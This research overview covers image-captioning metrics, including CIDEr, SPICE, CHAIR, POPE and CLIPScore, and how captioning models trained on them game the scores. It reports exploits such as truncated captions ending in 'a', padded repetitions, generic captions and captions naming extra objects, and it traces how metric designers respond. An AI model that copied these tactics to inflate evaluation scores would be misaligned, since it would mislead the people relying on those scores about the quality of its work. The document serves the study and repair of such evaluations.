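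The calculation also suggests why the captions stop after "a". The next word would have to be a noun, and nouns have high weights. If the references mention neither a rail nor a farmer, adding "rail" lowers the score exactly as much as adding "farmer", even though only the rail is in the image. A noun that matches the references can raise the score considerably. In an example from Li, Chen and Liu, a caption that ends "a toilet and a sink and a" scores 1.87 on a sum of CIDEr and SPICE, and a caption for the same image that finishes with "shower" scores 2.46. So finishing the phrase is the better strategy if the model can predict fairly reliably which noun the references contain, and stopping at "a" is better if it can't.

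### The missing end marker

Rennie and colleagues had already seen fragments such as "with a" and "and a" in 2016 and described a remedy in their appendix. Captioning models write a special marker to show that a caption is finished. If the reward calculation leaves that marker out, these fragments account for most of the gains, despite CIDEr-D's protections against gaming. When they counted the marker as a word, the problem disappeared.

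The last column of the table shows why. The plain caption now ends in the pair "fence" plus marker, which also occurs in the reference, so its score rises. The fragment ends in "a" plus marker, which matches nothing in the reference. I gave that pair a weight of only 1, but its real weight would be much higher because hardly any human caption ends in "a".

Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) tested this explanation in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*. They trained the same model four times with the end-of-sequence marker in the reward and four times without it, starting each pair of runs from the same weights. The average test score was 128.9 with the marker and 130.9 without it, but without the marker about half of the captions ended in fragments, nine in ten of which stopped at "a". Removing the fragments lowered the score to 127.3, below that of the model trained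 with the marker.

They also looked for the code of 25 published captioning models. Twelve included the marker, eight left it out, and the other five had no code available. Leaving it out raised scores by about as much as a year of progress, since the leading models of 2019 and 2020 were only 1.8 points apart.

The missing marker probably also explains the 46.44%, because the rate and the type of fragment are so similar. This isn't certain, because Guo and colleagues used a public implementation and don't mention how it treated the marker, and the version of that code that Hu and colleagues inspected includes the marker.

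Leaving out the end-of-sequence marker is a software fault, but it raises scores only because the metric is also faulty. The version of CIDEr-D researchers use to compare published models ignores the marker too, so it gives unfinished captions more points. As a result, a team that fixes its training code gets a lower score even though its captions are better.

### Problems that the marker doesn't solve

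dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, found a different exploit in captions that end properly. They trained models on Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which average 38 words, compared with about 10 for COCO, and vary far more in length. Each image has only one reference. The models learned to repeat words, and one caption for an aerial photograph contains "casas casas, mostrando casas casas" ("houses houses, showing houses houses").

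The length penalty also explains this. It depends on how many words are missing, regardless of the reference's length. A good 20-word description of an image with a 38-word reference keeps about 1% of its score. Padding it to 30 words with repetition raises that to 41%. CIDEr-D gives no credit for the repeated words, but the extra length raises the score far more than the repetition lowers it.

CIDEr-R makes the length penalty relative to the length of the reference and adds a penalty for repetition. Models trained on it wrote shorter captions without the repeated words, but this didn't make the captions accurate. For the aerial photograph, the model trained on CIDEr-D called the city Florianópolis and the one trained on CIDEr-R called it Brasília, so at least one was wrong. Removing length control altogether can also backfire. In *BalCapRL* (2026), a newer model trained without it wrote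 shorter captions than before, possibly to avoid hallucinations.

Training on CIDEr can also make captions too generic. Li, Chen and Liu tested whether a photograph in the test set could be identified from its caption. The right photograph ranked first for 38.9% of the captions from a model trained on CIDEr plus SPICE, and for 55.6% from a model without that training. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the second model had extra training to make its captions distinctive. Still, the first model gave two photographs the same caption, about a dog jumping to catch a frisbee, although in one the dog already had the frisbee in its mouth.

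### Adding SPICE to the reward

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a caption model on SPICE, which agreed better with human judgments than CIDEr did, and got long, repetitive sentences. One caption for a photograph of a fire truck included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". SPICE doesn't measure grammar or penalize a caption for repeating the same objects and relations.

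Liu and colleagues concluded that a metric has to give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those captions. In their view, SPICE gave those captions high scores but also gave high scores to captions that people did not like. The usual correlation tests did not reveal this because they contained no captions like the one about the bus.

Their solution was SPIDEr, which gives SPICE and CIDEr equal weight. The CIDEr half discourages the ungrammatical sentences that SPICE allows, but the combination doesn't reliably prevent fragments. Li, Chen and Liu also trained on CIDEr plus SPICE, and one of their captions ended in "a toilet and a sink in a". *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports its best overall results with CIDEr and SPIDEr, but it mostly used CIDEr because SPICE is slow to compute.

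### A critic trained on corrupted captions

Cui and colleagues wanted their learned metric, or critic, to be able to adapt to known exploits. Trained only to tell human captions from machine ones, it tended to take random strings of words for human writing, because people use more rare words than captioning models do. The researchers therefore added three kinds of corrupted human captions as bad examples:

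- captions of other images, including similar ones
- captions with some of the words in a different order
- captions with two or more words replaced by random ones

The trained critic was better than the older metrics at rejecting scrambled captions and random words. CIDEr and SPICE were good at rejecting captions from similar images but weaker on sentence structure. The corrupted examples weren't sufficient on their own, because a simpler version of the critic that couldn't model interactions between image and caption still gave high scores to human captions of the wrong image.

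The critic remains unproven as an answer to reward hacking. Cui and colleagues used it only to evaluate captions, left training a captioning model with it to future work, and wrote that gaming was "definitely a concern". Their method also retrains the critic for each captioning model it evaluates, so others couldn't simply adopt it as a fixed reward. And the critic learns to reject the three kinds of corrupted caption its designers thought of, which don't include captions that break off after "with a" or captions with a single wrong object.

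### What people thought of the trained models

Liu and colleagues had three raters grade each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. Only 38% of the captions from the model trained by imitation were rated better than "bad", compared with 87% of a sample of human captions. Training on a mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE gave significantly better captions than imitation, and training on SPIDEr beat the mix by another four percentage points. The model trained on the mix scored higher than the SPIDEr model on all four of those metrics, so the automatic scores ranked the two models in the wrong order.

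These ratings are good evidence that training on metrics can improve captions. But the raters never saw captions from a model trained only on CIDEr, so the ratings don't show that SPIDEr is better than CIDEr alone, although the paper claims it beats every other metric.

Guo and colleagues had volunteers compare such a model with a version that could only choose a next word if the resulting four-word sequence was common in the training captions, which ruled out the fragments. In 1,000 judgments on 200 images, the volunteers preferred the restricted version 400 times and the original 251 times, and called the rest a tie. The restricted version had the lower CIDEr score, 102.0 against 105.7.

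Neither study had people compare a model's captions from before and after training on CIDEr alone, and neither counted invented objects, which later work found to be more common after this kind of training.

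## Measuring objects that are not in the image

To count the objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain, a program needs a more complete list of the objects in each image than reference captions provide. The COCO dataset has such a list because people also labeled the objects in its photographs by category. Researchers first used these labels to insert known errors into correct captions, and a year later used them to find errors in captions generated by models.

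### One wrong noun

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017), Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues built almost 300,000 pairs from COCO captions. Each pair contains an original caption and a copy with one noun replaced by another from the same group, such as "bicycle" by "motorcycle" or "bird" by "dog". The researchers only replaced nouns that appeared in more than one caption of the image, and never used a replacement that was among the image's labeled objects. Of the possible wrong versions of a caption, they kept the one to which a captioning model gave the highest probability.

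When three raters judged whether an image's caption was correct, the majority was right in 92.9% of cases. The best model was right in 64.1%, where guessing would give 50%. To check whether the wording gave away the answer, the researchers also trained a model on the captions alone. It reached 55.6%, and they concluded that there was very little language bias.

That conclusion was wrong. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words in each caption, without their order or the image. Its accuracy was 89.3%. In 96.6% of cases, the replaced word influenced the verdict most, such as "ball" in "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes". Adding image features from a standard neural network didn't help. Adding the number of labeled objects in each category raised accuracy to 96.5%, above the human figure, but FOIL's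 creators had used the same labels to determine which replacements were allowed. According to Madhyastha and colleagues, FOIL's creators acknowledged the bias and were working on a fix.

A blind test can therefore miss a text-only shortcut if the blind model is too weak to find it. The shortcut matters less when researchers use FOIL to test metrics such as CIDEr, which are not trained on its wrong captions. A scorer trained on FOIL or similar edits could learn which words tend to be replacements and ignore the image.

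### How CHAIR counts invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, wanted to measure the mistakes that captioning models actually make. Their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), works in four steps:

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for 80 COCO object categories. "Player" counts as a person, for example. A special rule prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog. All words outside the list are ignored.
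3. It finds the objects in the image's human captions in the same way and adds the categories that people labeled in the image.
4. Any object in the machine's caption that is missing from this combined set counts as hallucinated.

Both the labels and the captions are necessary, because using either alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. People call many things a "table" that the labels don't include, because the COCO category is "dining table". Captions also often leave out labeled objects.

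CHAIR has two versions, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions.

The four captions from the CIDEr and SPICE example show how this works. COCO has categories for horses, cows and people, but not for fences or rails. In the table, we assume that "farmer" is on the list of words for a person.

| Caption | Objects counted | Hallucinated |
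|---|---|---|
| Two horses stand by a fence. | horse | none |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a rail. | horse | none |
| Two horses stand by a fence with a farmer. | horse, person | person |
| Two cows stand by a fence. | cow | cow |

Two of the five objects are hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 40%, and two of the four captions contain a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs is 50%. Unlike CIDEr and SPICE, CHAIR penalizes the farmer and not the rail, but it never checks whether the image contains a rail, and it would also miss an invented barn.

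In an example from the paper, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. One of the caption's three objects is hallucinated, so its CHAIRi is 33%. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is correct. The caption with the bench scored 87 on CIDEr, while the correct one scored 54. The caption with the bench also scored higher on SPICE, and only on METEOR did the correct caption score higher.

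### More CIDEr, more invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. They used the standard COCO test set of 5,000 images.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an invented object before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
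| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but hallucination got worse in three of them. It worsened most in TopDown, which also had the largest increase in CIDEr. The improvement in FC is small enough to be due to chance, but the change in TopDown is too large for that.

The paper hypothesizes that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough. This fits the earlier calculations, in which guessing a noun raised the average score of a model that was often right.

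Some of the increase may come from keeping five candidate sentences while writing each caption, as all the models did. This usually reduced hallucination after imitation training but sometimes increased it after CIDEr training. When the CIDEr-trained Att2In kept only one candidate, its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 10.8%, the same as the imitation-trained version with five. The paper doesn't give the one-candidate rate for TopDown.

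Adversarial training had the opposite effect. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish the model's captions from human ones, and the captioning model learns to write captions that the second network classifies as human. This lowered one model's CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3, but also lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 10.7% to 8.2%. An earlier human evaluation had found the two versions' captions comparable in quality. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that an invented object is a strong clue that a machine wrote the caption, so the model learns to avoid it. They didn't test this explanation, but the result shows that CIDEr can drop a lot without captions becoming less accurate.

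### How well the older metrics detect hallucination

The researchers also calculated the Pearson correlation between each caption's score and the absence of an invented object.

| Model | SPICE | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Att2In | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| TopDown | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three metrics correlate with hallucination, but weakly, and the correlation is lowest for the model with the fewest invented objects. This is partly because a yes-or-no property that applies to few captions can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If the scores followed a bell curve, a metric that ranked all of TopDown's hallucinating captions last would still reach a correlation of only about 0.56, and the actual values are less than half of that.

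CIDEr can give a higher score to a caption that names an absent object if enough of the caption's other words match the references. For one photograph without a cat, the TopDown model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", while a version modified so that it could not name absent objects wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". CIDEr gave the first caption 69.7 and the second 52.5.

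In the human study, crowd workers rated captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5, with three raters per caption. For each image, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ratings and the metric's scores for the five captions, then averaged the correlations over the images. They repeated this after adding 1 − CHAIRs to the metric's score.

| Metric | Alone | With CHAIRs added |
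|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 |
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 |

The gains are small but similar for all three metrics, which suggests that CHAIR measures something people care about that the other metrics don't. Small gains don't show that people care little about hallucination, because the average includes many images on which CHAIR could make no difference. If all five captions of an image have the same CHAIR value, adding CHAIR can't change the correlation for that image. Based on the five models' hallucination rates, about 60% of images would have no flagged caption if the models made their mistakes independently. The true share is probably higher, because models often make the same mistakes.

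The study also doesn't show how accurate CHAIR is, because the workers rated how much they liked a caption and didn't mark which objects were wrong. A check of CHAIR against that kind of marking came five years later.

### Guessing the next object from the words

A captioning model can invent an object because it misreads the image or because the object usually goes with the words it has already written. Rohrbach and colleagues trained two extra models to tell these causes apart. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. An error's image consistency is the probability the image model assigns to the wrong object. Its language consistency is 1 divided by the wrong word's rank in the language model's predictions, so the most likely next word scores 1 and the fourth most likely scores 0.25.

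For an image of a plate of food, one captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model's top guesses were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's first guess for the last word was "fork", so the error probably came from the language model.

Removing TopDown's ability to focus on parts of the image raised the share of captions containing hallucinations from 10.8% to 14.2%. Also removing the information about where things are in the image raised it to 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated more made errors more consistent with the language model, while those that hallucinated less made errors more consistent with the image model. Over the course of training, errors also became less consistent with the language model and more consistent with the image model.

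These correlations come from a few versions of one model, and an error can fit both sources, because a fork is plausible next to a plate and may also resemble something in the photograph. But other patterns in the data support the same conclusion. The most frequently invented object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top", and captions of beach scenes mentioned surfboards that weren't there. On test images that combined objects the models had not seen together in training, TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

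### What CHAIR misses

CHAIR only checks for objects in its 80 categories, so it can't detect an invented guitar. It also treats everything within a category as the same, so it accepts a duck where the image has a goose, since both count as birds. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka et al., 2023) gives an example of both problems, in which a model writes "A man playing the guitar" about a child playing the drums and CHAIR finds no mistake. Colors, actions, positions and numbers don't affect the score.

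CHAIR also penalizes correct captions. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) describes a caption that correctly mentions a stove and a bottle, both of which CHAIR counts as hallucinated because the image's record contains only "orange" and "person". CHAIR also ignores context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption saying that an empty park looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, which CHAIR counts as hallucinating a person. The paper still uses CHAIR to label hallucinations, but excludes every instance of the word "orange" because CHAIR doesn't distinguish the color from the fruit.

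Short captions also have an advantage, because CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions and a caption that mentions no listed objects can't contain a hallucinated one. This hardly mattered in 2018, when captions had about nine words and Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between length and hallucination. It matters much more for VLMs. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them with two similar instructions, one for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description".

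| Model | Words, short caption | CHAIRs | Words, brief description | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 36 | 25.4% | 99 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64 | 32.7% | 91 | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 12 | 15.0% | 46 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25 | 9.5% | 116 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 9 | 3.7% | 8 | 3.4% |

For each of the four models that wrote more, the rate nearly doubled or rose by even more. CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, depends less on length. MiniGPT-4's CHAIRi rose only from 6.7% to 9.2% when it wrote almost five times as many words. But LLaVA still ranked ahead of MultiModal-GPT on CHAIRi with one instruction and behind it with the other.

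### POPE asks the model directly

To avoid this problem, Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE, which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways:

- random: any absent object
- popular: absent objects that are common across the dataset
- adversarial: absent objects that often appear together with the ones in the image.

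For the horse photograph, an adversarial question might ask about a person. InstructBLIP, the best model, answered 88.7% of questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular one and 74.4% in the adversarial one. This drop is more evidence that models guess based on which objects usually appear together.

Three of the five models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. POPE's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and always answering "yes" gives a score of 66.7. This weakens one of the paper's arguments for POPE, that LLaVA's F1 score barely changed across four wordings of the question (66.7 to 68.7), while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption instructions. LLaVA was one of the models that nearly always answered "yes", so its F1 score had little room to change. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) later found that such response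 biases cause large gaps between equivalent versions of yes-or-no tests, though caption-based tests also did poorly on this check.

Li, Du and colleagues checked POPE against the captions of the two models with more balanced answers, not against human labels of hallucinations. InstructBLIP's captions included none of the 1,303 objects it marked absent, and MiniGPT-4's included 5 of 1,445. So the answers reflect what these models write, but POPE can't show whether a particular caption is wrong. It also inherits mistakes in the COCO labels. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled the images, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably.

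### OpenCHAIR and ALOHa

Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR to remove CHAIR's limit of 80 categories. It covers about 2,400 kinds of object. A language model wrote about 5,000 captions with unusual objects, and an image generator produced an image for each. To score a new caption of one of these images, a program extracts the caption's objects and asks a language model whether an image with the original caption contains each of them. The hallucination rate is the share of "no" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers.

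They also had people check both metrics' object-level decisions on captions from four models. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of real objects a metric accepts and the share of hallucinated objects it catches. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for CHAIR and from 0.93 to 0.95 for OpenCHAIR. The total counts across the four models are less favorable to OpenCHAIR.

| | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
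|---|---|---|
| Objects checked | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Hallucinated according to people | 45 | 199 |
| Of these, caught by the metric | 31 | 197 |
| Real objects wrongly flagged | 8 | 167 |
| Hallucination rate according to people | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Hallucination rate according to the metric | 2.3% | 21.3% |

OpenCHAIR catches almost every hallucination, but nearly half of the objects it flags are in the picture. The language model only reads the original caption, which, like other reference captions, leaves out much of what is in the image. If the caption is about a dog running near a tree, the generated picture may well contain grass, and a model that mentions the grass loses points. CHAIR misses almost a third of the hallucinations among its own 80 categories, though its two kinds of error partly cancel out in the overall rate. The metrics scored different images and different objects, so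 the columns aren't directly comparable. Both ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but with only 45 hallucinations, that isn't strong evidence for CHAIR.

OpenCHAIR can help check whether an improvement on CHAIR is real. TLC-A, a method that chooses among candidate captions by how confident the model is about COCO objects, lowered one model's CHAIRs from 3.5% to 2.8% but left its OpenCHAIR rate at 19.2%. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained the same model on a reward that combined a penalty for contradicting the references with a measure of similarity to them. This lowered CHAIRs to 3.1% and the OpenCHAIR rate to 18.3%. But when they removed the penalty for diverging from the starting model, it began to write captions like "a painting of some items", which are hard to contradict and say very little.

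*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) still uses natural images and reference captions but replaces CHAIR's word list. A language model extracts the objects from the caption and the references, and an object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to those from the references. ALOHa then matches each object in the caption with one from this combined list to maximize the total similarity in meaning. Each object's score is its similarity to its match, and the caption's score is the lowest of these. If the image shows a dog, "wolf" therefore lowers the score less than "potato" does. ALOHa also doesn't penalize objects that the caption describes as only possible.

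The ALOHa paper tests its metric on FOIL and on HAT, a set of 400 machine-written captions in which experts marked every wrong word. It also introduces nocaps-FOIL, a version of FOIL with objects from outside COCO. The table shows how often each metric identified a wrong object in captions that contain an error.

| | HAT | FOIL | nocaps-FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 6.7% | 79.0% | 14.4% |
| ALOHa | 20.3% | 40.0% | 45.2% |

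CHAIR easily beats ALOHa on FOIL because the replaced nouns come from the COCO categories that CHAIR covers. HAT is a better test because experts labeled real mistakes, and both metrics do badly on it. Its errors include wrong verbs, numbers and relations, which neither metric can find. About a third of the captions contain an error, so ALOHa's lead is roughly 27 captions to 9. A version of the image-based metric CLIPScore was about as good as ALOHa at detecting which HAT captions had errors, but it can't identify the wrong word.

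### Use in 2025 and 2026

CHAIR and POPE are still the usual choices. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, reports that no single measure of hallucination has become standard and that researchers currently report these two alongside accuracy or CIDEr. Its description of current practice doesn't mention OpenCHAIR or ALOHa, though *AdaIAT* (2026) uses OpenCHAIR on 2,000 images as an additional test. FOIL is still used to test caption metrics, including in the 2025 comparison by Sarto and colleagues.

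Researchers now apply CHAIR to much longer texts than it was designed for. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) follows a common procedure, in which a model describes 500 COCO images "in detail" in up to 140 tokens (words or parts of words). To catch models that score better merely by saying less, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) also reports the average length and an F1 score that accounts for how many of the image's objects the caption mentions. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) includes an F1 score for the same reason.

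POPE also still appears in new work, such as *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), which adds similar questions about Pascal VOC, another collection of labeled photographs. Three of every four added questions are about objects that are not in the image, so a model that always answers "no" would be right 75% of the time.

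## Scoring captions against the image without references

CIDEr and CHAIR both depend on human-written captions of the same photograph, but people can judge a caption from the photograph alone. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues introduced CLIPScore, a metric that also needs no reference captions and is built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. It agreed with three sets of human ratings better than any earlier metric in their comparison.

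### How CLIPScore works

CLIP consists of two networks. One divides an image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and turns it into a vector of 512 numbers. The other turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images and captions from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions and, for image i, minimizes

−log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/T) ],

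where vᵢ is the image's vector, tⱼ is the vector of the j-th caption in the batch, and T sets how much small differences matter. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption out of the batch. A second term does the same for picking the right image for each caption.

During CLIP's training, the other captions in a batch mostly describe unrelated pictures, so CLIP can usually find the caption for the horse photograph just by recognizing horses. It rarely has to notice that a caption that gets the horses right also mentions a farmer who isn't there.

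CLIPScore uses the trained networks as they are:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

where v is the image's vector and c is the vector of the caption with the words "A photo depicts" in front of it. In practice the cosines lie between about 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over a range from 0 to 1. It doesn't change any rankings.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has three numbers, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the photograph and (0.5, 0, 0.87) for the caption. Both have a length of about 1 and only their first numbers give a nonzero product, so the cosine is about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. CLIPScore is then 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. The formula has no separate check for whether a farmer mentioned in the caption is in the photograph, so an invented farmer lowers the score only if the word moves the caption's vector away from the image's.

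If references are available, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine with any reference.

### Better agreement with people, mixed results on errors

The table shows how the metrics did on the expert ratings of Flickr8K and on FOIL, where the wrong caption differs from the correct one by a single noun. BERTScore uses word vectors from a language model to compare a caption with the references, and doesn't use the image.

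| Metric | τ × 100 with expert ratings | FOIL, one reference | FOIL, four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 39.2 | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 51.2 | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 91.0% | 92.6% |

Higher agreement with people did not reliably mean better detection of errors. CLIPScore leads CIDEr by seven points on the expert ratings, a large gap compared with the three points between METEOR and SPICE. But on FOIL, CLIPScore beats CIDEr only when CIDEr has a single reference. BERTScore has the lowest τ in the table, 12 points below CLIPScore, yet it detects the wrong noun more often than CLIPScore does.

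FOIL favors metrics that use references, though, because it only replaces nouns that also appear in another caption of the image, while CLIPScore has to rely on the image itself.

Hessel and colleagues also ran an early image-swap test, in which CLIPScore compared pairs of captions for clip-art scenes after the images were randomly shuffled. It matched people's choices 53% of the time, the same as a rule that picks the longer caption. It did much better with the right images, so its score depends on the image.

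Another worry was that CLIP's training data might have included the test photographs. The researchers therefore collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, and had two captioning systems describe each one. CLIPScore picked the caption that most of the three human judges preferred in 86% of cases. But the judges preferred the caption from Microsoft's system 81% of the time, so always choosing that system would have done nearly as well.

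On news photographs, CLIPScore matched people's choices only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR. News captions often contain facts that aren't visible in the picture, such as which charity organized a tour of the apartment shown. On image descriptions from Twitter, CLIPScore correlated far better than the other metrics with ratings of how useful the descriptions would be to blind readers (τ = 48.4). But the only "references" available were the texts of the tweets, and the raters were sighted.

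### UMIC and PAC-S

Two other metrics add training on captions. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, started from UNITER, a model that processes an image and a text together and estimates whether they match. They looked through 200 captions with poor human ratings to see what was wrong with them, and then damaged human captions in similar ways:

- They replaced 30% of the words, choosing only nouns, verbs and adjectives.
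- They used captions of other images, half of the time from similar ones.
- They repeated or removed words.
- They shuffled the word order.

Training pushes the scores apart until the human caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the damaged one. In one example, a caption mentions three giraffes, but the image shows two. UNITER alone scored the caption 0.77, UMIC scored it 0.35, and the human rating on the same scale was 0.20.

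Since most Flickr8K captions don't fit the image they are paired with, Lee and colleagues also collected 1,000 new ratings for captions from four captioning models. In their measurements, UMIC's τ fell from 46.8 on Flickr8K to 32.8 on the new captions, and CIDEr's fell from 41.9 to 30.7, so UMIC's lead shrank by more than half.

In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) thought CLIP's weakness was its training data, since captions from the web are often badly written. For their metric, PAC-S, they retrained CLIP's last layers on COCO. They added synthetic pairs by having one model write a new caption for each photograph and another generate a new image for each human caption. The formula is the same as CLIPScore's, but with a factor of 2 instead of 2.5. PAC-S reached a τ of 54.3 on the expert ratings and 89.9%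 on FOIL.

### Captions that differ only in the answer to a question

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested these three metrics on a harder kind of minimal-error pair. They built each pair from a question about an image, such as what color the grass is:

1. ALBEF, a model trained to answer such questions, gave an answer that matched none of the human answers.
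2. A language model turned the question and the wrong answer into a sentence, such as "The color of the grass is green."
3. It did the same with the correct answer.

This gave 38,383 pairs, excluding yes-or-no questions. The two captions in a pair share far more words than correct and incorrect captions in the older Composite dataset, with an average overlap (F1 score) of 0.73 compared with 0.22. The errors are also realistic, because a model produced them from the image. For example, a model asked about the color of a person's yellow pants might answer "red" because there is a red car nearby.

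The table shows how often each metric failed to score the correct caption higher than the wrong one. Guessing would fail 50% of the time. The other two columns come from separate tests, in which the wrong caption was a negated or a shuffled version of the correct one.

| Metric | Wrong answer | Negated | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 46.34% | 41.36% | 34.32% |
| UMIC | 45.99% | 44.24% | 9.18% |
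| PAC-S | 46.84% | 41.83% | 43.05% |

All three metrics are close to guessing on the wrong answers. For 2,000 of these pairs, five people each chose the caption that matched the image better, and the majority was wrong in 15.4% of cases. Part of the human error rate comes from flaws in the data. An expert checked 100 of ALBEF's supposedly wrong answers and found that ten were right. These flaws can't explain the metrics' results, though. If CLIPScore fails on half of the mislabeled pairs, removing them would lower its failure rate only from 46.3% to about 45.9%.

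These results are much worse than CLIPScore's 87% on FOIL. FOIL replaces one object with another, which CLIP's training prepares it for. Ahmadi and Agrawal's pairs also cover colors, numbers, times and brands. Their sentences are stiffer than normal captions, which may make them harder for the metrics to score.

In another experiment, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, with the name of an object in the image, or with a random answer. These are the average scores for 23,841 sets of captions, with each metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

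| Answer in the caption | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.474 | 0.242 | 0.527 |
| Object in the image | 0.526 | 0.354 | 0.601 |
| Random | 0.458 | 0.275 | 0.522 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S gave their highest average scores to nonsensical captions that name something in the picture. For one image, CLIPScore gave "The color of the grass is giraffe" 0.74 and the correct caption, "The color of the grass is brown", 0.41.

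UMIC did far better here, and its low score for plausible wrong answers seems to conflict with its 46% failure rate on the first test. It probably did better because the researchers drew these answers at random from other questions of the same type, which resembles the word replacements in UMIC's training. ALBEF's mistakes are harder to spot because they often fit something in the image.

CLIPScore also rises with the number of objects that a caption names. Sentences naming one object, such as "There is a person", averaged 0.45, compared with 0.51 for two objects from the image and 0.56 for three. Scrambled sentences with three objects still got 0.54, more than unscrambled sentences with two. A captioning model trained on CLIPScore could therefore gain more from listing another object than from writing a proper sentence.

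### The Cobra Effect experiment

Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for training captioning models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* to look for flaws in the metric. The title refers to a story from colonial Delhi in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The researchers first trained a standard captioning model to imitate COCO captions, after which its CIDEr score was 110.5. They then used self-critical training for 20 passes through the data, with a different metric as the reward in each run. BLIPScore is CLIPScore with another image-text model in place of CLIP, and InfoMetIC is designed to find wrong words in a caption and image regions that the caption leaves out.

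| Metric used as reward | Its score before | Its score after | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Each metric rose in its own run, while CIDEr fell sharply every time. The drop in CIDEr alone would be weak evidence of worse captions, because the new captions were longer and CIDEr has a length penalty. A 20-word caption keeps only about 25% of its score if the reference has ten words. In the CLIPScore run, METEOR barely changed, from 27.4 to 27.3.

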